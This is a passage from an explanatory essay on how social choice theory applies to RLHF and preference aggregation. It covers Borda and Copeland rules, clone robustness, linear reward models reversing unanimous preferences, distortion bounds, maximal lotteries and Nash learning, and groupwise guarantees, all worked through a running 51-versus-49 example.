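The preferences over A, B and C are the same in every row. In the second row, the 51 do better only because they have less to lose if talks fail. In the third, the 49 already have what they want and can refuse every change. A good compromise makes the outcome less sensitive to the fallback. If c is 0.8 and the fallback is worth 0 to the 49, choosing C for certain still maximizes the Nash product unless the fallback is worth more than about 0.59 to the 51.

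Peitler and Schlag suggest expressing each person's gain as a share of their largest possible gain and adding up the shares. This method satisfies the expected utility axioms, but its result still depends on the fallback. In the first row of the table, it would also pick A, leaving the 49 with nothing.

For an AI system, the fallback might be the existing model, no model, or whatever the developer would release without consulting anyone. A developer who can release a model alone has a strong bargaining position, and a method that takes this fallback as given will carry that advantage into the objective.

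### Agreed norms instead of aggregated preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that AI systems should be aligned with norms that the people affected have negotiated for each system's role, rather than with aggregated preferences. For instance, self-driving cars should obey the rules of the road, and an assistant should help its user without harming others. They call this approach *contractualist*, after theories that base morality on principles people could agree to.

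Part of their argument is that the judgements developers collect are often not about people's own welfare. If you ask users whether they would enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted stories, most might say yes, but their answer is little evidence of whether the model should do it, since copyright holders might deserve a veto. Similarly, if most annotators do not notice a certain form of discrimination, giving every judgement equal weight will train the system to overlook it too.

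Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that people's utilities are comparable, or even that one person's preferences are always complete. They think optimising the preferences of all humanity is computationally unmanageable. They also consider it politically unrealistic, because companies must satisfy investors and obey governments, and whoever controlled such a system would hold enormous power. Norms are less demanding, because people who disagree about the value of almost everything can still agree on limits that leave each of them better off.

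Supporters of aggregation can reply that people also have to agree on the norms. Halpern and colleagues observe that even the principles used in constitutional AI come from aggregating preferences. Negotiation therefore moves the problem to the choice of norms, and removes it only if everyone agrees.

Harsanyi's theorem strengthens this reply. If a system's choices do not maximise any positively weighted sum of people's utilities, they violate either the expected utility axioms or the Pareto condition. With c at 0.4, the two groups might settle on the norm that no policy may leave anyone with nothing. If that norm is applied to the policies themselves, it selects C, although all 100 people would prefer a fair coin toss between A and B. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do not think rationality requires the expected utility axioms, so they can accept some violations of them, but a norm that makes everyone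 worse off by their own account is harder to defend.

They suggest that if people fail to agree, developers could use norms that people *would* agree to, and that each group can have its own norms where a system hardly affects outsiders. They admit that disagreement is more dangerous when one group's system harms another group, but they expect people to agree more easily on norms than on a way of weighing everyone's preferences. That expectation is plausible for basic safety rules, but less so for the policy on medicines, where the two groups share an assistant and disagree about the norm itself.

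One proposed condition for a fair agreement is that everyone should gain compared with a fair starting point. If that starting point is worth 0 to everyone, the condition rules out adopting A or B with certainty. It still allows C, a coin toss, and a lottery with a 99% chance of A. To choose among these, the 51 and the 49 would need a bargaining solution or some other aggregation rule.

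## Which voting rule does training on human feedback apply?

Under idealised conditions, a reward model fitted to many people's comparisons ranks responses by Borda's rule.

### From comparisons to Borda scores

Most reward models rely on the *Bradley–Terry model*, named after a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It assumes that each response y has a score r(y), and that a person who compares y with z prefers y with probability

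σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

If the scores are equal, this probability is 50%. If y's score is 2 higher, it is 88%.

Training searches for the scores that make people's actual answers as probable as possible. Each comparison in which y beat z adds a loss of

log(1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z)))),

and the developer minimises the total. A comparison costs 0.13 if the winner's score is 2 higher than the loser's, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 2.13 if the winner's score is 2 lower.

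To see which ranking this produces, suppose people compare every pair of responses equally often, the developer has unlimited data, and training can set each response's score independently. Let P(y, z) be the share of people who prefer y to z.

1. Take one pair and raise r(y) slightly. The average loss on this pair changes at a rate of σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z), which is the predicted share of people who prefer y minus the actual share.
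2. At the minimum, no small change in r(y) can lower the total loss, so these differences add up to zero over all of y's rivals. The model's predicted average win rate for y therefore equals the actual one, which is y's Borda score.
3. Now count a comparison of each response with itself as a tie. This adds the same half point to every response's total. The predicted total for y is then f(r(y)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over all responses z. The function f is the same for every response.
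4. Since σ is an increasing function, f is too. One response therefore has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

If a response wins every comparison, the score that best fits the data is infinite. Developers can prevent this by adding a penalty for large scores, and the ranking still follows the Borda scores.

The equation in the second step is much older than RLHF. Halpern and colleagues trace it to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo and note that Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently. Anderson and colleagues published the link to Borda's ranking in 2009. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) then proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the link holds for RLHF when people's answers depend on something missing from the data, such as who made each comparison.

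In the running example, suppose everyone always picks the policy they prefer. Policy A then gets 51 votes against each of its two rivals, for a total of 102 Borda points, while C gets 100 and B gets 98. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are about 0.027 for A, 0 for C and −0.027 for B. According to these scores, A should beat C with 50.7% of the votes and B with 51.3%. A actually gets 51% against each, which is the average of the two predictions.

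### What the rule favours

Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda's rule rewards broad acceptability more than strong support from part of the group. With only three policies, C narrowly loses despite its broad appeal. But suppose people also compare policy D, which everyone values at 0.2. The 51 now rank the policies A, C, D, B, and the 49 rank them B, C, D, A. C has 200 points, A has 153, B has 147 and D has 100. C now wins easily because all 100 people prefer it to D, while only 51 prefer A to D.

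Critics object that Borda's rule can favour bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. In the example, C also wins only because the options include D, a policy that nobody wanted.

Broad acceptability in this sense depends on how often people prefer a response, not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather see other content than information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. RLHF therefore trains the chatbot to mention the grant less often, which benefits most users slightly but greatly harms the students who need the grant.

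Developers often take a majority vote on each comparison before they fit the reward model. According to Halpern and colleagues, this turns Borda's rule into the *Copeland rule*, which ranks responses by how many one-on-one majority votes they win. A 51 to 49 result and a unanimous one produce the same label, so a response's average win rate becomes the share of majority votes it wins.

Borda's rule and Copeland's rule can pick different winners. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two of five people rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. Red wins under Borda's rule, with 7 points to blue's 6 and green's 2. Blue wins under Copeland's rule because it beats each of the other colours by 3 to 2. Blue would also win under Nash learning from human feedback, which trains on the comparisons without a reward model.

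The Copeland rule does not favor a compromise either. Suppose three of the 49 people move C to the top of their ranking, as in the earlier discussion of Arrow's independence condition. C then beats A by 103 Borda points to 102, but A still wins both of its majority votes, so it comes first under Copeland.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF respects majority preferences if a single evaluator labels each comparison. This is weak reassurance when opinion is almost evenly divided, because if people split 51 to 49 on a question, a randomly drawn evaluator sides with the minority 49% of the time.

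### How strong optimisation magnifies a small lead

The reward model produces scores, but users receive responses. Halpern and colleagues give the formula that connects the two when training works perfectly. The trained system's probability of giving response y is proportional to

(original probability of y) × e^(k × r(y)),

where k measures how hard the developer optimises. It is the reciprocal of the weight on the penalty for drifting away from the original model.

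Suppose the original model follows A, B and C with equal probability. With the scores computed above, the results are:

| Strength k | A | C | B | Expected utility for each of the 51 | Expected utility for each of the 49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 42.5% | 32.6% | 24.9% | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 93.1% | 6.5% | 0.4% | 0.98 | 0.06 |

The preferences are the same in every row. If two of the 51 people joined the other group, B would have the narrow lead instead, and at k = 100 the system would follow B 93.1% of the time. A developer who recruits a slightly different set of people could therefore end up with the opposite system. Majority labels make this worse because they turn every 51 to 49 result into 100 to 0, so the scores are much further apart before optimisation begins.

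### Near-duplicate responses

An answer's Borda score depends on the set of answers it is compared with, and a language model can easily fill that set with paraphrases of a single answer. Social choice theorists call such near-duplicates *clones*.

In the version of the example where C leads A by 103 points to 102, A can overtake C only by appearing more often in the data. If we add ten paraphrases of A, and people split evenly between any two versions of A, each version of A has 602 points. C has only 593, because it loses to each paraphrase by 49 to 51.

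*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) defines a condition that rules this out. A training method is *robust to approximate clones* if, when a response sufficiently similar to an existing one is added, the two get almost the same score and the other scores change very little. The paper proves that standard reward learning does not meet this condition.

They repair it by weighting each response by how unique it is. They represent responses as points in a space where similar responses are close together. A response's weight is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. In one illustration, the space is a square with responses at three of its corners, weighted 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When they add a near-copy of one of the 0.375 responses, that response and its copy receive 0.025 and 0.395, while the other two weights fall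 only to 0.34 and 0.24. Each comparison counts in proportion to the product of the two responses' weights, and the final ranking follows the weighted average win rate. In the example with ten paraphrases, if A, B and C each represent a third of the space, the eleven versions of A share one third between them. C's weighted win rate is then 51% and A's is 50.7%, so C is first again.

Procaccia and colleagues tested the idea on descriptions of Paris. They used the language model GPT-4o mini to write the descriptions and to play three types of evaluators, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Standard training gave the highest average score to descriptions about romance, but after the researchers added clones, it gave the highest average score to those about art. When training used the weights, the clones made little difference. The experiment shows that clones can change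 the result, but it doesn't measure how often they do. The researchers say that ordinary answers to such a prompt may not fall into such clear categories.

The guarantee also relies on two assumptions. One is that people split almost evenly between near-copies. Suppose D is C with clumsier wording, instead of a mediocre compromise, and everyone notices. The rankings are the same as before, so C still gains 100 points from its comparison with D, which has nothing to do with how the assistant should handle medicines. Uniqueness weights do not prevent this. If C and D share a third of the space equally, C's weighted win rate is about 58%, compared with 51% for A.

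The other assumption is that we have already decided which responses count as similar. Halpern and colleagues point out that robustness depends on how we choose to represent responses and measure the distance between them. For example, two answers about a medicine may differ by one digit in the dose. A measure based on wording would classify them as clones, even though the difference matters to a patient.

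### How a reward model can reverse a unanimous preference

Borda's rule respects unanimity. If everyone prefers y to z, y gets a higher score because it does at least as well as z against every other response and also beats z. Training keeps this guarantee only if it can set each score independently. A real reward model must also score responses that nobody has compared, so it calculates all its scores from one shared set of parameters.

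The simplest case is a *linear* reward model, which describes each response by a list of features and gives each feature a weight. Let the features be detail and warmth. A has 2 units of detail and 1 of warmth, C has 1 of each, and B has none of either. The utilities of the running example fit these features exactly:

- for each of the 51: (detail + 3 × warmth) / 5;
- for each of the 49: 1 − 0.8 × detail + 0.6 × warmth.

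The groups disagree about detail, but all 100 people want more warmth.

The best-fitting linear reward model for their comparisons of A, B and C scores A 0.027 above C, and C 0.027 above B. A and C differ only by one unit of detail, so the weight on detail is 0.027. C and B differ by one unit of each feature, so the two weights also add up to 0.027, which makes the weight on warmth zero.

C′ is a variant of C with 0.1 units less detail and 0.1 units more warmth. It is worth 0.84 to each of the 51 and 0.94 to each of the 49, so everybody prefers it to C, which is worth 0.8. But the reward model ranks C′ below C because it has less detail.

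Here the developer could fix the problem by asking people to compare C′ with the other responses. But Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that more comparisons are not always enough. They start with three responses that have the same features as A, B and C, and add a near-copy of each. The data include everyone's preferences over all six responses. Everyone prefers one of the near-copies to its original, but the fitted model ranks that near-copy lower. The two responses are so similar that ranking them wrongly adds almost nothing to the loss, so the weights mainly reflect the comparisons on which people disagree.

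Ge and colleagues prove that for the Bradley–Terry loss, and every other loss in a broad class of convex functions, some set of features and preferences makes a linear reward model reverse a unanimous preference. Each of these losses can also violate *pairwise majority consistency*, which requires the ranking to agree with every majority vote whenever a linear reward can do so. They also show that any rule that must produce a linear reward, and uses only the majority's preference on each pair, will sometimes violate unanimity.

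A proposed alternative, *Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality*, fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it considers the responses that some linear reward could place there without reversing a unanimous preference, and picks the one with the highest Copeland score. This satisfies both conditions, but the developer has to give up ordinary training by minimising a loss. The rule also assumes that a linear reward can describe each person's ranking.

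### Enforcing the conditions in training

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that unanimity can still fail with a more flexible reward model. The reward can be a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width above one and limits on its parameters. In both cases, unanimity can fail with only two features and three voters. Hollender and Kraiczy expect the same of deeper networks and transformers, but they have not proved it.

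Hollender and Kraiczy have more success with changing the data. Under a linear reward, a comparison depends only on the difference between the two responses' features, which has a direction and a length. They prove that if these differences cover all directions uniformly and have equal length, a linear reward respects every unanimous preference, even on pairs that nobody has compared. Their proof assumes that at least two voters want different things. With such data, each voter's loss depends only on the length of the learned weight vector and how closely its direction matches that of the voter's own weights. If the learned weights reversed a unanimous preference, we could lower every voter's loss by turning them towards what everyone wants.

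For the Bradley–Terry loss, the learned direction is then the average of all the voters' directions, each scaled to the same length. In the example with detail and warmth, the weights are proportional to −0.23 for detail and 0.78 for warmth. The ranking is C′, C, A, B, which respects the unanimous preference for C′ over C but places C above A, although 51 people prefer A. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that pairwise majority consistency can fail in this setting, but they are not sure it is desirable. Consistency would require the reward to switch completely from one group's direction to the other's as soon as a majority changed sides.

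The developer can easily make the lengths equal by rescaling the comparisons, but may need to reweight the data or collect more to make the directions uniform. Whether the directions count as uniform also depends on how we measure the features. If we measured warmth in units a hundred times smaller, the same method would rank A above C. As with clones, the guarantee depends on how we choose to represent responses, and people's preferences do not determine that choice.

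Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, take the data as given and ask how far a reward must depart from a linear one to meet the conditions. They add a separate correction to each response's score, then look for the smallest total correction that satisfies every unanimous and majority preference by some minimum margin. If majority preferences form cycles, they drop enough of those preferences to break the cycles, but never a unanimous one. A solution exists for any set of preferences. With m responses, the total correction never needs to exceed the margin times m²/4, and in the worst cases it must be at least half that.

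The difficulty is that the corrections exist only for responses in the data. To score a new response, the developer has to use the linear part alone, which may still violate the conditions. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore propose a second method that also penalises the linear part for comparisons it gets wrong, in exchange for larger corrections. They tested both on data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system for group deliberation, in which groups of five people had each ranked four statements written by a language model. The table shows how many preferences the linear part reversed, averaged over samples of 500 groups:

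| Method | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majority preferences reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest total correction | 0.65% | 1.91% |
| Penalty for errors in the linear part | 0.44% | 1.72% |
| Bradley–Terry loss | 2.24% | 22.71% |

The improvement is large, and the new methods also took less computing time than the Bradley–Terry loss. But even the better method reverses some unanimous preferences. The researchers counted errors on the same comparisons they had used to fit the rewards, so we can't tell from the results how the methods would rank new responses.

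There is little to say against ruling out reversals of a unanimous preference, since they help nobody. Enforcing majority preferences is more contentious. In the running example, majority consistency requires A to rank above C, however good a compromise C is.

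## How much welfare is lost when only comparisons are known?

In the running example, both Borda's rule and majority voting choose A, although C would give people far more utility on average. That calculation assumed that, given two policies, everyone always picks the one they prefer. Real people sometimes pick the other one, especially when the two are almost equally good for them, so the frequency of these mistakes contains information about how strongly people prefer one policy to the other.

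Suppose each person has their own utilities and prefers x to y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where σ is the S-shaped function from the Bradley–Terry model. The number β measures how reliably people's answers follow their utilities. At β = 5, each of the 51 people picks C over A 27% of the time, because they prefer A by only 0.2. Each of the 49 prefers C by 0.8 and picks it 98% of the time. C therefore wins about 62% of its comparisons with A. As people's answers become more reliable, this lead disappears:

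| β | The 51 pick C over A | The 49 pick C over A | C's share against A | Majority winner | Borda winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26.9% | 98.2% | 61.8% | C | C |
| 10 | 11.9% | almost 100% | 55.1% | C | C |
| 20 | 1.8% | almost 100% | 49.9% | A | C |
| 30 | 0.2% | almost 100% | 49.1% | A | A |
| No noise | 0% | 100% | 49% | A | A |

When A wins, average utility is 0.51 instead of 0.8, so the best policy is about 1.57 times as good as the chosen one. The group does worse when its members answer more accurately, because without noise, preferences of 0.2 and 0.8 produce the same answer.

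### Populations that give the same answers

Noise does not always provide enough information to find the best alternative. An example with two populations at β = 5 is adapted from a construction in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025). In the first population, 319 of every 1,000 people value response x at 1 and y at 0, while the other 681 value x at 0 and y at 0.2. In the second, x and y are swapped.

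In both populations, x wins half of the comparisons. But x's average utility is 0.319 in the first population and 0.136 in the second, with y's averages reversed. If each person answers only one question, a developer cannot determine which population the answers came from, even with an unlimited number of them. Choosing x gives the higher average utility in the first population but loses more than half of the achievable average utility in the second.

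This happens because σ flattens out. The 319 people's preference is five times as strong as the other group's, but it moves their answers only about twice as far from 50%. Halpern and colleagues point out that comparisons could reliably identify the response with the highest average utility only if the probability of choosing a response rose linearly with the utility difference.

For small β, σ is close to a straight line over the relevant range. At β = 0.1, C should win 50.7% of its comparisons with A, and its lead over 50% is almost exactly β/4 times the 0.29 difference in average utility. But such a small lead is hard to detect. A developer would need about 19,000 comparisons for the lead to reach two standard errors, while about 70 would be enough at β = 5.

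### Distortion

*Distortion* measures how bad the loss can get. Let W(x) be the average utility of alternative x, and W(f) the average utility that rule f delivers after seeing a very large number of comparisons. The distortion of f is the largest possible value of

(the highest W(x) of any alternative) / W(f)

over all populations. A distortion of 1 would mean that the rule always finds the best alternative. A distortion of 2 means that it always delivers at least half of the best achievable average utility.

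Researchers first studied distortion for rankings without noise. As Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik (2026) explain in *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice*, no rule that picks a single alternative has finite distortion unless we restrict people's utilities. If each person's utilities are non-negative and add up to 1, the best such rule has distortion that grows like m², where m is the number of alternatives, and the best rule that chooses by lottery has distortion that grows like √m. A language model has so many possible responses that neither bound is much use. Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik therefore assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of d features of a response, with suitable restrictions on the weights and features. With lotteries, the best distortion then grows like √d, however many responses there are. This is a large improvement, but √d is still about 32 for 1,000 features.

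Gölz and colleagues instead make no assumption about the pattern of people's utilities, except that they lie between 0 and 1, and rely on noise in the answers. The number of alternatives then no longer limits what a rule can guarantee. They prove that if each person answers one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many alternatives. For large β, this is close to β/2.

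The proof extends the example with x and y to thousands of responses. Suppose the 319 people value one special response at 1 and the rest at 0, while the 681 value the special response at 0 and each of the others at 0.2. Every comparison still splits evenly, so the answers can't be used to identify the special response. For any rule, there is some choice of the special response that the rule will almost certainly miss, and average utility will then be 0.136 instead of 0.319, a ratio of 2.34. If we lower the 0.2 towards zero and adjust the sizes of the two groups to keep every comparison even, the ratio rises towards 2.53, which is the bound for β = 5.

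Gölz and colleagues show that, even when each person answers several questions, the bound applies to any rule that gives a *Condorcet loser*, an alternative that loses every one-on-one majority vote, a probability of at most 1/m. A slight change to the example makes the special response a Condorcet loser. Correlations between a person's answers might still help a rule do better, but the rule would sometimes have to favour an alternative that a majority rejects in every comparison.

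Borda's rule, which ordinary reward modelling approximates, does not reach the bound. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is at most the square of the bound, and they also give a minimum for it. Their formulas give the following values:

| β | Chance that someone picks an alternative worth 0 over one worth 1 | Best possible distortion | Distortion of Borda's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 1.08 | 1.12 to 1.17 |
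| 5 | 0.7% | 2.53 | 3.48 to 6.42 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 8.03 to 25.0 |

If people make the mistake in the second column 1% of the time, β is about 4.6 and the best possible distortion is 2.34. Gölz and colleagues call this reasonable for a worst-case guarantee, but it means a system could deliver as little as 43% of the average utility it could have provided.

The same problem affects rankings of AI systems. Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two anonymous models, fits a single set of Bradley–Terry scores to everyone's choices. If its users want different things, the top-ranked model may give the average user much less utility than another model on the list.

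### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

A *maximal lottery* does reach the best possible distortion. Let M(x, y) be the share of people who prefer x to y minus the share who prefer y to x. A lottery p is maximal if, for every other lottery q,

the sum of p(x) × q(y) × M(x, y) over all x and y is at least 0.

In other words, if we draw one alternative from p and another from q, people prefer the one from p at least half the time on average. Germain Kreweras introduced the idea, and Peter Fishburn later developed it systematically.

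If some alternative beats every other by majority, the maximal lottery always picks it. Otherwise, it divides the probability between several alternatives. Among the 23 voters in the earlier example, X beats Y by 1 vote, Y beats Z by 3, and Z beats X by 7. The maximal lottery gives each alternative a probability proportional to the margin between the other two, which is 3/11 for X, 7/11 for Y and 1/11 for Z. Against Z, for example, the lottery picks X, which loses by 7, with probability 3/11, and Y, which wins by 3, with probability 7/11, so its average margin is zero. Its average margin against X and against Y is also zero.

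We can also describe this as a game in which two players each choose a lottery. The first player gains the average margin of her lottery over her opponent's, and the second loses the same amount. Because the game is symmetric, neither player can guarantee more than zero, and a lottery that guarantees zero is maximal. With a small number of alternatives, a computer can find a maximal lottery by linear programming, choosing the probabilities that maximize the lottery's worst average margin against any single alternative.

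*Nash learning from human feedback* applies this method to language models. The developer trains a model to predict which of two responses people will prefer, without giving each response its own score. There are far too many possible responses for linear programming, so training uses *self-play*. It compares the policy's responses with those from its current or earlier versions and updates the policy to win more often. The aim is a policy that no other policy beats on average.

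The proof that maximal lotteries reach the bound is short. It replaces the curve σ with straight lines, so that win rates tell us something about average utilities. Take one person who values x at u and y at v:

1. If u is at least v, the person's chance of choosing x exceeds 50% by at most β(u − v)/4. This is because σ bends downwards to the right of zero and stays below its tangent there, which has a slope of 1/4.
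2. If u is below v, the curve lies below the straight line that connects its values at −β and 0. The chance of choosing x minus 50% is then at most βℓ(u − v), where ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β. This is a negative number.
3. Since ℓ is never more than 1/4 and utilities are never negative, both limits are at most β(u/4 − ℓv). Averaging over everyone, x's win rate against y minus 50% is at most β(W(x)/4 − ℓW(y)).
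4. A maximal lottery p wins at least half the time against the best alternative x\*. The limit in the third step must therefore be at least zero when we put p in place of x and x\* in place of y, which means that W(x\*)/W(p) is at most 1/(4ℓ).

Writing out ℓ gives exactly the earlier lower bound. At β = 5, ℓ is about 0.099 and 1/(4ℓ) is about 2.53. Swapping x and y in the third step gives a lower limit on the same win rate, so the win rate lies between two linear expressions. The proof for Borda's rule needs both limits because the Borda winner only has to do at least as well as the best alternative against a random rival, and need not do well against that alternative directly. Gölz and colleagues therefore use the linear limits twice, which produces the square.

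A maximal lottery is optimal in the worst case, but other rules can be better for some populations. In the running example, it already picks A at β = 20, while Borda's rule still picks C. Halpern and colleagues add that exact copies of a response do not affect a maximal lottery, but near-copies can, however close they are to the original.

### What happens when the policy must stay close to a reference

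Nash learning keeps its guarantee when the system must stay close to a *reference policy*, the model as it was before RLHF. Both players must then choose policies close enough to the reference, and the fourth step of the proof compares the result with the best of those policies. For RLHF, by contrast, Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion can grow exponentially with β.

Their proof uses a population with one large group and one tiny one. At β = 10, about 1 in 2,200 people belong to the tiny group, and the utilities of three responses R, S and T are:

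| Response | Utility for the large group | Utility for the tiny group | Average utility | Share of comparisons won against T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.035% |
| S | 0 | 1 | 0.00045 | 0.050% |
| T | 1 | 0 | almost 1 | – |

R would win 73% of direct comparisons with S. But if people see T more than about 3,100 times as often as R or S, the scores of R and S depend almost entirely on how they do against T. S does slightly better against T because the tiny group always supports it. The reward model therefore scores T highest, followed by S and then R.

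This does no harm if the system can choose T. But if the reference policy rarely gives T and divides its other responses evenly between R and S, the limit on drift allows the system to shift probability from R to S but not to make T common. RLHF then moves nearly all the probability to S, although R would have given 220 times as much average utility. The same applies to *direct preference optimisation*, a popular method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, because it is equivalent to RLHF in this analysis. Gölz and colleagues also show that if the two responses in a comparison are not drawn independently, RLHF's distortion can be unlimited for any value of β.

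Oko, Ulichney and colleagues reach a much more favourable conclusion in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*. Haghtalab is an author of both papers. They study RLHF with *reward clipping*, which limits how extreme the rewards can be, and find that the exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the reference policy and the distribution that determines which responses people compare. If B is an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probabilities under the two distributions, then in a representative case the distortion grows like β × B, apart from logarithmic factors. If the distributions are the same, it grows only like β, which is the best possible rate up to a constant.

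The results do not contradict each other, because Gölz and colleagues had left open what happens when the two distributions match. The results also rest on different assumptions about the data and the rewards. The worst case in the earlier paper allows any mismatch, and its proof requires an enormous one. At β = 10, the proof makes T so unlikely under the reference policy that B exceeds 44,000. If the reference policy instead gave T once in a million responses, RLHF could raise T's share to about 9% within the proof's limit on drift. Average utility would then be above 0.12 instead of 0.00045, because T is so much better than R and S. The summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* likewise describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

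How reassuring this is depends on where a developer's comparisons come from. The distributions should be similar if people compare responses that the reference model produced. They may differ a lot if the developer reuses comparisons of other models' responses or picks unusual responses to test. RLHF could also do several times worse than Nash learning, because its guarantee holds only "up to a constant", while Nash learning's is exact.

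### Guarantees for overlapping groups

A group can do badly even when average welfare is high. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) ask whether a system could give every group the same guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population. They assume the system knows which groups each user belongs to, for example from account settings, and may treat users differently.

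If the groups do not overlap, the developer can run Nash learning separately for each one. But one user may be a nurse, a parent and over 65, and the system can give her only one lottery over responses. The developer could in principle solve this by treating each combination of memberships as its own group, but 20 groups have more than a million combinations, most of which would contain few users or none.

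The algorithm, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback, keeps one lottery for each group. When a user arrives, it combines the lotteries of all her groups, asks her for one comparison and uses the answer to update those lotteries. After enough comparisons, no fixed lottery beats the resulting policy by more than a small margin within any group. The linear limits on σ then apply to each group's average, as before. At β = 5, every group gets at least about 39% of the average utility it would get from its own best fixed lottery, apart from an error that shrinks with more data.

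The number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so adding groups requires few extra comparisons. Smaller groups need more data in total, roughly ten times as much for a group with 1% of the users as for one with 10%. The algorithm can reduce the data needed by collecting comparisons of responses that its current policy is likely to give. With six responses, this reduces the main factor in the data requirement from 15 to 5.

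No method can improve on the 39% if group membership reveals nothing about people's preferences. Brodkey and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee for groups whose members want similar things. It depends on the *shortfall*, the difference between the average utility if each member got their own favourite and the average utility of the group's best single lottery. The policy loses at most (1/(4ℓ) − 1) times the shortfall, plus the error from limited data. If we treat all 100 people in the running example as one group, the shortfall is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. At β = 5, this guarantees an average utility of about 0.49, compared with 0.32 from the general bound. If we treat the 51 and the 49 as separate groups, both shortfalls are zero. The system can then learn to give A to the first group and B to the second, so everyone gets a utility of 1.

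Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per respondent for training and measured utility with held-out ratings. The distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.08, against 1.28 for Nash learning, so that group got roughly 93% of the utility its best fixed lottery would have given it, instead of 78%. In a second study, a language model rated six answers to one question. The algorithm lowered distortion for every group evaluated in the two studies.

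The coffee experiment is a favourable case for the method because one person's drink does not affect anyone else. It also used simulated comparisons, so it does not test whether real people's mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry model. The method cannot help the two groups in the running example if they must share one policy on medicines.

### Rules for other measures of welfare

Distortion measures the worst-case loss in average utility, but a developer may care about typical cases or about the people who do worst. Armstrong and Mattei (2026) study both in *Optimal Voting*. They assume that people submit complete rankings without noise, and that each voter's utilities are drawn independently from the same distribution, which favours no alternative in advance.

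One family of welfare measures includes average utility, the Nash product and the utility of the worst-off person. For each measure in the family, when there are many voters, the best rule on average is a *scoring rule*, which gives an alternative a fixed number of points for each position in a voter's ranking. To maximise average utility, the points for a position should equal the expected utility of the alternative that a voter puts there. If all utilities between 0 and 1 are equally likely, this is Borda's rule, so a rule with a poor worst case can be the best one on average. For the Nash product, the points should equal the expected logarithm of that utility. With three alternatives and the same distribution, if a first place is worth 1 point and a last place 0, a second place is worth 2/3, compared with 1/2 under Borda's rule.

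If the aim is to help the worst-off person, the best scoring rule is *veto*, which gives one point to every alternative except a voter's last choice. In the running example, C gets 100 points, A gets 51 and B gets 49. More generally, C wins whenever a second place is worth more than 0.51 points, so the rule for the Nash product also chooses it, while Borda's rule narrowly does not. Using a scoring rule amounts to assuming how much people value their second choice. That assumption can be wrong, since veto picks C however little people value it.

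Armstrong and Mattei also consider rules that draw the winner at random, with chances proportional to the points. Of these, the rule that gives points only for first places is best on average for every welfare measure in the family. In the running example, it would pick A with probability 51% and B with probability 49%, for an average utility of 0.50. Drawing the winner in proportion to veto points would give 0.65. The two groups' preferences are far from independent draws, so the rule that is best on average may not be best for them.

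The developer could also ask better questions. Halpern and colleagues note that one comparison per person cannot distinguish a population in which everyone is indifferent from one that is evenly split between strong opposing preferences. Both produce a 50–50 result, but they call for different decisions if we care about the worst-off. A second answer from each person helps tell them apart. At β = 5, if people answer the same question twice with independent mistakes, indifferent people give matching answers half the time, while people who value one response at 1 and the other at 0 do so almost 99% of the time.

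According to Halpern and colleagues, researchers have shown that two comparisons per person can be enough to identify the mix of preferences in a population, and therefore to maximise any welfare measure. This requires further assumptions, such as that people's utilities depend on known features of the responses. Asking people to pick the best of three responses can provide similar information, and how long they take to answer may also indicate how strongly they feel.

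## What can one person be guaranteed in a single decision?

A rule that does well on average can still leave some people with nothing. Someone who must accept a rule before knowing how others will use it may want to know how badly they could do. *Worst Case in Voting and Bargaining* (Bogomolnaia, Holzman and Moulin, 2021) defines a *guarantee* as the welfare that each person can secure even if everyone else acts together against them.

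The idea comes from the mathematics of dividing a cake. If one person cuts and the other chooses, the cutter can secure half of the cake's value by making two pieces they like equally. Suppose instead that both people name the share they want, and neither gets any cake if the demands add up to more than the whole. Then neither person can secure any cake, because the other might demand all of it.

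Bogomolnaia and colleagues apply this to group decisions by treating all people alike and all alternatives alike. The guarantee a rule can provide then depends only on the number of people, n, and the number of alternatives, m. They express the guarantee in terms of ranks, where rank 1 is a person's worst alternative and rank m is the best.

### Veto tokens

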